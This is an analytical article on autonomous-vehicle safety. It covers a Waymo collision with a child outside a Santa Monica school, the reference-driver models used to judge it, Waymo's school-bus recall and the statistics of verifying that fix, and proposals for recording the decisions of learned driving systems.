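At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, the Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went to the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

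The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise car, by contrast, had tried to pull over by itself with a woman underneath.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so the Waymo had probably left the school zone about two seconds before it hit the girl. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone. Police said the girl had crossed the street away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

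NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked, with other double-parked vehicles and other children nearby. The NTSB, which has video from the car and from a school camera, describes a queue of vehicles. In both accounts, the Waymo was passing a line of stationary vehicles outside a school at drop-off time.

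In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car moving at 14 mph has

(14 / 6)² ≈ 5.4

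times the energy it has at 6 mph. If Waymo is right, its software may have spared the girl a serious injury. But the NTSB's account gives no impact speed, and The Robot Report noted that the human figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

### Putting a human in the car's place

To make this kind of comparison, engineers reconstruct the scene from recorded data, including the positions and speeds of everyone involved. They then run it again with a reference driver model in place of the software and compare the two outcomes. This method is called counterfactual simulation because it estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different.

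Waymo did not name the model it used, but its description fits NIEON, its researchers' model of a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, and Waymo replaced one of the drivers with its software. In the 16 cases where another road user's sudden move forced the software into an emergency manoeuvre, the software avoided 12 collisions and the NIEON model avoided 10.

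The reference driver is better than most real ones. It never looks away from the road, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such person exists. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) simulate this driver braking straight ahead, swerving left and swerving right, and count whichever works best, while a real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome.

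However, the reference driver takes over only once the emergency has begun, at the speed and position the software had already set. In Santa Monica, it would have been travelling at 17 mph because the Waymo was.

### Two models of human reaction

People do not have a single reaction time. They respond faster when a danger develops quickly, and it is often unclear when the danger began. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, deal with both problems by measuring from the first surprise. A driver expects the car ahead to keep moving, for example, and then sees it brake for no visible reason. The clock starts at the first evidence against the driver's expectation. The time from then until the evidence is conclusive is called the ramp-up time. Engström and colleagues fitted a straight line to 36 crashes and near-crashes in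 which one car closed on another from behind:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time,

with both times in seconds. If the evidence is conclusive at once, the driver responds in 0.63 seconds. If it builds up over a full second, the driver takes 1.1 seconds. These times include moving the foot to the brake pedal and the delay before the car begins to slow.

UN Regulation 157, the motorway lane-keeping rule, contains a simpler model with a fixed delay. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how this model handles a car that cuts in from the next lane. The table compares the regulation's model with Waymo's published model.

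| | Waymo's model | UN Regulation 157's simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | At the first surprising evidence | When the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane |
| Delay before braking | 0.63 seconds plus 0.47 times the ramp-up time | 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk plus 0.75 seconds to brake, or 1.15 seconds |
| Strongest braking | 8.3 metres per second squared | 7.6 metres per second squared |
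| Time to reach it | About 0.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Can it swerve? | Yes | No |

The UN driver also waits to brake until it is less than two seconds from a collision. Olleja and colleagues tested it on 38 cut-ins in which real drivers had narrowly avoided a crash, and it crashed in three. The test was slightly harsh because it left out cut-ins in which the real driver had crashed. But the model also tended to brake later than the real drivers, even though it is meant to represent a careful driver.

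The regulation has a second model, which brakes gently when it detects a developing risk. In the same test it generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Neither UN model covers a child stepping out from behind an SUV, so neither could settle the argument about Santa Monica.

### The impact-speed calculation

A simple formula shows why a fraction of a second matters so much. Let v be the car's initial speed, d the distance at which the hazard appears, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. The car covers v·t before it starts to brake, which leaves d − v·t for braking. Braking over that distance reduces the square of the speed by 2a(d − v·t), so the impact speed is

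v_impact = √(v² − 2a(d − v·t)).

The formula applies if the car starts braking before the impact but is still moving when it hits. It leaves out the time the brakes take to reach full strength, so its results are slightly too low.

Suppose that a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 7.6 metres per second, or 17 mph, and that the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the impact speed is

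√(7.6² − 2 × 7 × (5 − 7.6 × 0.2)) ≈ 3.0 metres per second,

or just under 7 mph. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it is

√(7.6² − 2 × 7 × (5 − 7.6 × 0.6)) ≈ 7.2 metres per second,

or 16 mph. The slower driver uses up 4.6 of the 5 metres before the brakes come on. The distance and delays are invented, but the results resemble Waymo's figures, so its claim is physically plausible.

The results are also very sensitive to the distance. If the child appears 6 metres ahead, the faster driver stops in time and the slower one hits her at about 14 mph. At 4 metres, the faster driver hits her at 11 mph and the slower one at 17 mph. Anyone checking Waymo's claim would therefore need to know, to within a few tens of centimetres, where the girl was when she came into view.

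Waymo's comparison depends on its software having started to brake about 0.3 seconds before the simulated human, based on Waymo's own speeds. At the same deceleration, the software's slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and the simulated human's slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. The software therefore had 2.3 metres more in which to brake, a distance a car covers in about 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

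### When the clock starts

An error of 0.3 seconds in marking when the human's response time starts would be as large as the whole advantage. When Engström and colleagues fitted their model, two people watched each video and marked when the surprise began. They discussed any case where their answers differed by 0.3 seconds or more. For smaller differences, one of them chose the final value after considering the other's. Such errors partly cancel out over 36 events, but not in a reconstruction of one collision.

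The moment the girl appeared from behind the Suburban is easier to time than a car's gradual slowing, but it can still be disputed. A driver might have glimpsed her head above a bonnet or her feet below a bumper before she was fully in view. The car's sensors are also in different places from a driver's eyes, so she may not have become visible to both at the same moment. If a human noticed her 0.3 seconds earlier than the model assumed, the 16 mph impact in the example would fall to about 10 mph. Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who testified against Tesla in the Key Largo case, wants Waymo to release its video partly for this reason. She told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that it would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

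Assuming a slower human reaction would make Waymo look better. Engström and colleagues cite an older rule of thumb that drivers need 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise intrusion. With that delay, or the UN model's 1.15 seconds, the driver in the example would hit the child at the full 17 mph. Waymo's estimate of 14 mph is therefore based on a rather quick human, and the software probably reacted faster than most people would have.

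Outsiders cannot reproduce the 14 mph figure, even with the published formula. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) mentions separate proprietary models for different hazards, including someone who emerges from behind an obstruction. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo assumes faster human reactions when it tests for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, but they do not give the values. Waymo's description of its model as "peer-reviewed" offers limited reassurance, because reviewers can judge whether a method is reasonable but did not check the distances and times that Waymo used for this collision.

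### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo made the wrong comparison. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful human would have adjusted to the risk before any child came into view. He writes that a child appearing from between vehicles at drop-off time is "not an exotic, unexpected event". Waymo's model leaves out anything a driver would have done about that risk beforehand.

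The table applies the formula to the same imaginary child, 5 metres ahead, at different initial speeds.

| Initial speed | Impact speed with a 0.2-second delay | Impact speed with a 0.6-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 7 mph | 16 mph |
| 15 mph | Car stops | 12 to 13 mph |
| 11 mph | Car stops | Car stops |

A human driving at 11 mph, despite reacting more slowly, would have done better than the software at 17 mph. The software would also have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. Driving 100 metres at 11 mph instead of 17 would take about seven seconds longer, and the Waymo had no passenger to delay.

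Waymo's own research also supports Koopman's point. In the Chandler study, Scanlon and colleagues counted 36 potentially avoidable collisions in which the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. Ordinary caution, such as keeping to the speed limit and slowing early, prevented 20 of them before an emergency arose. The software avoided only two more collisions than the reference driver did, because it reacted faster. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover how drivers handle blocked views, and they suggest a second reference model for that kind of caution.

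A cautious driver may also react sooner, because they are watching the gaps between the cars with a foot already over the brake. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot account for this kind of preparation before an emergency begins.

There is a good case for Waymo too. The car was already travelling 8 mph below the limit. Many people drive past schools faster than that, and the table shows that a driver at 25 mph would have hit the child much harder. The comparison may therefore have favoured the human by giving the reference driver the Waymo's speed. Koopman's suggestion to Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route is unconvincing, because the car had just dropped someone off at the school.

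Hindsight can also distort the judgment, because after any collision an investigator can find a lower speed that would have prevented it. A car that drove slowly enough to rule out every collision would hardly move, so a fair test has to use what the driver could have known beforehand. Here, that included the school, the time of day and the stationary vehicles blocking the view. Those facts justified a lower speed whether or not a child ran out, and slowing down would have added a few seconds to the trip. Koopman therefore has the better argument about how the car should have approached the queue, although Waymo is probably right about how well the car reacted.

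### The careful and competent driver

British law already has a standard that covers both caution and reactions. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court must consider the circumstances the driver could be expected to be aware of, and any others the driver knew about. A human driver who had just dropped off a passenger outside a school could be expected to know that children might be nearby.

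The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to software. It requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also requires more than the quick reactions of Waymo's reference driver, because a careful person slows down where the view is blocked.

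UN Regulation 157 uses almost the same words, requiring a car to minimise certain risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. But the phrase does not specify how fast a car should drive outside a school. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for the newer UN regulation on automated driving, under which manufacturers would explain how they interpreted the standard. They could use reference drivers, other methods or a combination, and regulators would not presume that any approach was better. This flexibility is sensible while the models are as imperfect as Olleja and colleagues found. But it also lets a manufacturer choose a model that leaves out its software's weakest point, so regulators should examine each model's assumptions, starting with the car's speed.

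It is also unclear whether the standard applies to a whole fleet or to each decision. A fleet could injure far fewer people than careful humans would and still drive too fast past schools. Kusano and colleagues judge Waymo's software over groups of similar scenarios because they consider it impractical to beat the reference driver in every scenario. This approach is reasonable when deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, since we don't expect even careful drivers to avoid every crash. But a particular mistake that engineers could correct is not excusable just because the fleet does well on average. Koopman argues that the public will judge these cars crash by crash. Engineers also have reason to examine each crash, because they can learn from its details what to change.

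According to its opening document, NHTSA will investigate whether the car used "appropriate caution" near the school, a question that Waymo's model leaves out. It will also examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, the same number that Waymo recalled the month before over their behaviour around school buses. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published its conclusions by early December 2026.

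Waymo may already have some of the data needed to judge the car's caution. Kusano and colleagues write that Waymo's cars record the traffic around them, so the company may be able to tell investigators how fast people drive past that school, and others like it, when children are arriving. Ordinary drivers are not always careful, so their average speed should not become the target. But if the more cautious drivers usually pass a line of stopped cars at 10 or 12 mph, investigators could rerun the reconstruction with a reference driver who starts at that speed.

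## Waymo and school buses: did the repair work?

A month before the Santa Monica collision, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because its software could drive them past school buses stopped for children. It had installed a correction in all of them by 17 November 2025. Its cars still passed stopped school buses that winter, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the correction had worked. Investigators have reported no collisions in these incidents, so the case is a test of how well a company can repair a fault before anyone is hurt.

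### The Atlanta video

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop and wait on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta with no safety driver came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it and drove away along its left side. On the way it passed close to students getting off. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to Korosec's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025).

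NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an evaluation on 17 October. It had only one case, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its own bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported no violations, but the footage showed 19 by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

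### From a log to a fleet update

To turn one bad manoeuvre into a design change, engineers first search the fleet's logs for similar ones. They might look for every time a car detected a school bus with its stop arm out and moved before the arm folded back. Sorting the results by date and software version shows whether the problem is old or began with an update.

Waymo described its search for the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed for the recall. The first event it traced to the fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and traced the increase to an update that most of the fleet had received in mid-September.

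The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. An older feature was meant to stop Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the older feature then made the car drive on. Waymo says the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

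Engineers can replay a set of similar events to see whether a changed version of the software would have waited. Replay becomes less reliable once the new version acts differently from the old one. The recording comes from a car that drove on, so it lacks what the sensors would have recorded if the car had stayed still. Engineers have to simulate the rest, including how other drivers would have reacted.

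They must also check that the correction has not broken anything else. In regression tests, they run the new version through a large collection of earlier situations and compare the results. For this change, they would want to check that a car still makes way for an ambulance and sets off again once the bus has finished loading or unloading. These tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks how a new fault of this kind could have got through Waymo's validation. He adds that, if the fault was new, the millions of miles driven with earlier software were a poor guide to how the new version would behave around school buses.

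The last step is to install the corrected software in every car. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo reported "successful validation" but did not describe the tests. It began the release on 5 November and completed it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. A gradual release limits the damage if the new software has its own fault, but the cars still waiting for it keep the old fault.

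On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had fixed the problem and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on 2 December to file one and submitted the report eight days later. No car had to visit a workshop, but the recall committed Waymo to a written description of the defect and a date by which it had corrected every car. NHTSA could then check later incidents against both.

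### Incidents the recall does not explain

Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. Austin alone had filmed 19 violations by then. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, at least seven violations there had another cause, unless Waymo overlooked some that the fault caused. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations going back to May 2025, three months before Waymo produced the faulty update. The correction could therefore have worked as designed and still not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing buses.

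The first violations reported after Waymo's repair are weak evidence that it failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the school district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports five violations after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. All five happened before 17 November, when Waymo finished releasing the update. The district still had good reason to feel misled, since Waymo had given its assurance on the first day of the release.

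Later incidents are better evidence of whether the repair worked. After a Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 1 December, the district's police chief told Fox Business that the changes had not resolved the problem (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 19 December a Waymo drove past a bus as a child was preparing to cross the road to board it. By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations.

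### The question on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented later incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no median, so traffic in both directions had to wait.

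An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

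Unlike emergency braking, this decision left time for human approval. The car had stopped, and waiting longer would have delayed an empty taxi by perhaps half a minute. A person did check and got the answer wrong, so lack of time cannot explain every failure of oversight.

The NTSB has not said why the worker answered no. The picture may have been poor, or the worker may have seen other drivers passing the bus and assumed its signals were off. Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong "no" could send a correctly stopped car past a school bus and kill a child. A wrong "yes" would only have delayed the car until the bus left.

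Suppose Waymo's cars ask this question 1,000 times a week and workers wrongly answer "no" once in 500 times. That makes two wrong answers a week. If the car needed the same answer from two workers, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in

500 × 500 = 250,000

questions, or about once in five years. In practice their mistakes would not be independent, because both would be looking at the same pictures. A safer rule would be for the car to stay put until its own sensors show the lights off and the arms folded, and to accept a "no" only when the bus is plainly parked and empty.

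The incident also shows why it matters how a company defines a defect. Waymo's recall covered software that moved a car to avoid blocking a bus. On East Oltorf Street, the car moved because a remote worker told it the signals were off. The engineering defect was different, but a child crossing the road would have faced the same danger. NHTSA had seen that remote assistance might matter, and in December it had asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what criteria its remote workers used to let a car pass a stopped bus.

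### How long a repair must go without an incident

A single incident can show that a problem continues, but it takes months without any to show that a repair worked. Austin had recorded 20 incidents by early December, about 15 weeks into the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Suppose all 20 came before a repair, and that the cars meet the same number of stopped buses each week. The rate before the repair is then

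20 / 15 ≈ 1.33 incidents a week.

A tenfold improvement would reduce it to 0.133. If incidents happen independently at an average rate r, the chance of seeing none in t weeks is e^(−rt). One week without an incident proves very little, because at a rate of 0.133 the chance of that is 88 per cent. To say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, engineers need a period so long that an empty record would have had a chance of no more than 5 per cent at that rate:

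e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = ln 20 ≈ 3.

This is the rule of three. After t weeks with no incidents, the rate is probably below 3/t. For a tenfold reduction, the period required is

3 / 0.133 ≈ 22 weeks.

The table gives the period for other targets, and for cases in which one or two incidents happen along the way.

| What the engineers want to show | Weeks needed with no incidents | With one incident | With two incidents |
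|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has fallen at all | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| It has fallen by more than half | 4 to 5 | 7 | 9 to 10 |
| It has fallen more than tenfold | 22 | 36 | 47 |

These are weeks when school is in session, since school buses don't run during holidays. A repair finished in mid-November could not pass the tenfold test until about the end of the school year, and two incidents would delay the result until well into the next one. The calculation also treats the earlier rate as exact, but that rate is based on only 20 incidents, so chance could have affected it. A test that allows for this requires about 24 weeks instead of 22.

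Austin's figures suggest that the improvement came later than the November update. The district recorded 19 violations in the first 12 or 13 weeks of school, about 1.5 a week. It recorded five more by mid-January, in probably about five weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the old rate there would have been seven or eight, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. But by early March the total number of tickets was only 25, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). At the old rate, the seven weeks from mid-January would have added about ten, and the chance of adding no more than one was roughly 1 in 3,000. Waymo had collected data on the district's buses in December, so a later change may have caused the improvement.

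Proving that a repair works takes a long time, so a company has to decide what its cars should do in the meantime. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's view of the risk. Eight hours a day, including both rush hours, is a lot for a taxi company to give up, but Koopman points out that Waymo had cheaper options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid school bus stops. Waymo should have taken one of them once it knew of the December violations. The tickets gave it little reason to, since 25 tickets at $300 each come to $7,500.

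### Changing mileage and changing scrutiny

The 22-week figure assumes that Waymo's exposure to school buses stayed constant, but it did not. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. A separate recall the following June, described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), covered up to 3,871, about a quarter more. If encounters with school buses also rose by about a quarter, 18 weeks without an incident would be as convincing as 22 were before. A steady number of incidents would then mean that each encounter had become safer, although children would be in danger just as often.

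The best measure of whether the repair worked is the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for every vehicle and the exact software version in each incident. With both, the agency could compare software versions instead of time periods. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of encounters a week.

Without that number, outsiders also cannot test Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's cars made 24 of those in the first half of the 2025–26 school year. To match the average driver, Waymos would have had to be about one in every 150 vehicles that met a stopped bus. That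 share seems far too high for a taxi fleet in a city of about a million people, so Koopman is probably right that Waymo's cars did worse, though perhaps not ten times worse.

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet encounters far more buses than any one driver does. But the cars all run the same software, which should make it easier to correct every car after the first few tickets.

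The number of reported violations also changes when people start looking harder for them. Suppose cars pass 100 buses illegally before a repair, and witnesses report 10 of those cases. The repair cuts illegal passes to 40, but publicity leads witnesses to report half of them. Reports double to 20 even though illegal passes fell by 60%. Reports can also fall without any improvement in the cars if a city loses interest or stops issuing tickets.

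### NHTSA's majority and Waymo's clean record

NHTSA opened a new investigation, a recall query, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

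Both statements can be true because they cover different periods. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 buses before the correction, 25 between then and the end of March, and none since. Most of the incidents would then have come after the correction, and Waymo would have had no citations since March. The latest Austin incident that investigators have announced fits this pattern. It happened on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

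NHTSA and Waymo also count different things. Waymo counts citations, which require a camera or a police officer, and an authority willing to issue them. NHTSA counts reported incidents, and its December request defined them broadly enough to include passing a bus whose stop arm was only starting to move. In Austin, 19 of the 25 tickets up to early March were for violations before the correction was complete, so NHTSA's majority must come from a different set of incidents. The agency has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the majority is or in which months the incidents occurred.

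The weekly rate of incidents could have fallen even if most of them happened after the correction, because that period was much longer. Thirty incidents in 35 school weeks is about 0.9 per week, compared with about 1.5 per week for 20 incidents in 13 school weeks.

If Waymo's claim is complete, it is strong evidence of improvement. Schools were probably in session for about 20 weeks between late March and early November. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without an incident in Austin would put the rate below 0.15 a week, about a ninth of the initial rate. Starting the count just after the last known incident makes any quiet period look better, but at the old rate the district would have expected more than 25 violations in those 20 weeks.

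This evidence supports Waymo's present software more than it supports the November 2025 repair. The cars kept passing buses after that repair, though it may have fixed the particular fault in the recall. The recall query could establish whether that fault remained or the later incidents had other causes, like the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall. It had not announced a result by early December 2026.

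### Cameras the company does not control

Waymo's own monitoring detected the event of 22 September that drew no citation, and its logs cover every city where it operates. But outsiders learned the scale of the problem from cameras that Austin had installed on all 519 of its school buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. When Waymo rejected the school district's assessment in November, the district could publish the footage. By contrast, the victims in Key Largo had to wait years for Tesla's recording, and regulators in San Francisco depended on Cruise to show them its video.

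The cameras also make Austin's counts more trustworthy than those from most other places. They filmed from the first day of school, weeks before the Atlanta video drew attention to Waymo, and they worked the same way before and after the correction. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody noticing a violation as it happens. A city without cameras may have few recorded incidents because nobody is watching for them.

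Bus cameras can show that a Waymo passed an extended stop arm, but on 12 January they could not have shown that a person in Michigan had told the car to go. The NTSB needed the record of the exchange with remote assistance to establish that. The cameras are also set up to send in footage only of suspected violations. If the district counted the Waymos that stopped as well, it could calculate the rate of violations per encounter without asking Waymo.

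## Recording why a learned driving system acted

Austin's bus cameras could show that a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus, but not why. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder that would store a robot's reasons as well as its movements. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. A robot that follows written rules can log the rule it applied. Recording a reason is much harder when a neural network turns camera images directly into a path, because the network may contain nothing a person would recognise as a reason.

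### The ethical black box

Their paper, *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), argues that investigators need such a recorder to find out why a robot caused an accident and who is responsible. In a blog post, Winfield imagines two investigations of a driverless car that has killed a girl on a bicycle. In the first, the police cannot read the car's data, so the manufacturer investigates. It blames an "unexpected situation", accepts liability and refuses to share the technical details. In the second, independent experts read logs in a standard industry format, explain the fault within days and make the manufacturer submit its correction for approval. The police in Key Largo were in much the same position as those in the first investigation.

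*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a robot data recorder. The box stores sensor readings, the commands sent to each motor and the positions the motors reached. It can also store the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. One sample entry has a code for turning left and the reason "obstacle detected". But the decision entry is optional, and manufacturers choose their own codes, so a robot could meet the standard without recording any reasons.

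The draft covers robots that work around people, such as care robots and toys, and its recording intervals would be too long for a car. It suggests recording movements every two seconds and camera images every ten. At 40 mph, a car travels 36 metres between movement records and 179 metres between images.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that the main groups needing access to a robot's reasoning will be the regulators who certify it and the investigators who examine its accidents. Insurers and courts would want the data too. In *Accidents will happen*, Ten Holter describes a research project on what self-driving cars should record and who should be able to read it. She warns that current recorders may store data that only the manufacturer can use.

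Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the researchers built working ethical black boxes for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, before they wrote the standard. They also presented the draft to policy makers at a roundtable with a British parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots*.

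*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the most informative trial, an accident staged in February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered exoskeleton that helped him lift boxes. In the story, the worker scuffled with a colleague, who fell, and a box later dropped on the worker's face. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the cast and read the log, which recorded 12 measurements every second.

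Every value in the log fell to zero when the worker was hurt, so the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. For the scuffle, the log showed no arm movement that would suggest a push, but a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor data, and the investigators had little confidence in the result. They realised afterwards that a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, and recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot was switched on and working. They also found the data hard to interpret, and warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

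### Why neural networks are harder

The sample entry about an obstacle works because a programmer wrote a rule for obstacles, and the robot can report when it applies that rule. Uber's software in Tempe also produced readable labels, such as "bicycle". An end-to-end driving model may have no such rules or labels, because it learns from recorded driving to turn camera images straight into a path, without a separate step that names the objects.

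In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) note that companies such as Wayve already use end-to-end models on public streets. The researchers built a small one to study. Its inputs are an image from the front camera, four seconds of the car's own motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The model condenses these inputs into 384 numbers, uses them to generate 50 possible paths, scores each path and chooses the one with the lowest score.

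A recorder could easily store the 384 numbers and the 50 scores, but an investigator would learn from them only that the car took path 31 because it had the lowest score. The numbers have no agreed meanings, and a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. For a car like this, the recorder should keep whatever engineers need to reproduce the model's decision, so that they can experiment on it.

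### What an exact replay needs

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Camera and other sensor data exactly as the model received it | Cropping, resizing or reordering the images can change the output |
| The car's speed, recent motion and route instruction | The model uses them as well as the images |
| Several seconds of earlier data | The model may use recent history |
| The exact version of the software and the model | An update can change the numbers the model learned |
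| The time at which each input arrived | A late image may miss one decision and affect the next |
| Random seeds and other settings | Some models use random numbers to generate a path |
| The type of computer chip and how it ran the calculation | Rounding can differ |
| The model's original output | Engineers can check that the replay matches it |

*Execution replay and debugging* explains that when an input interrupts a program, engineers replaying the run must reproduce the input's timing as well as its content.

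Randomness affects the output of models that use diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines it into a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one such model. A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a replay with the same seed uses the same noise.

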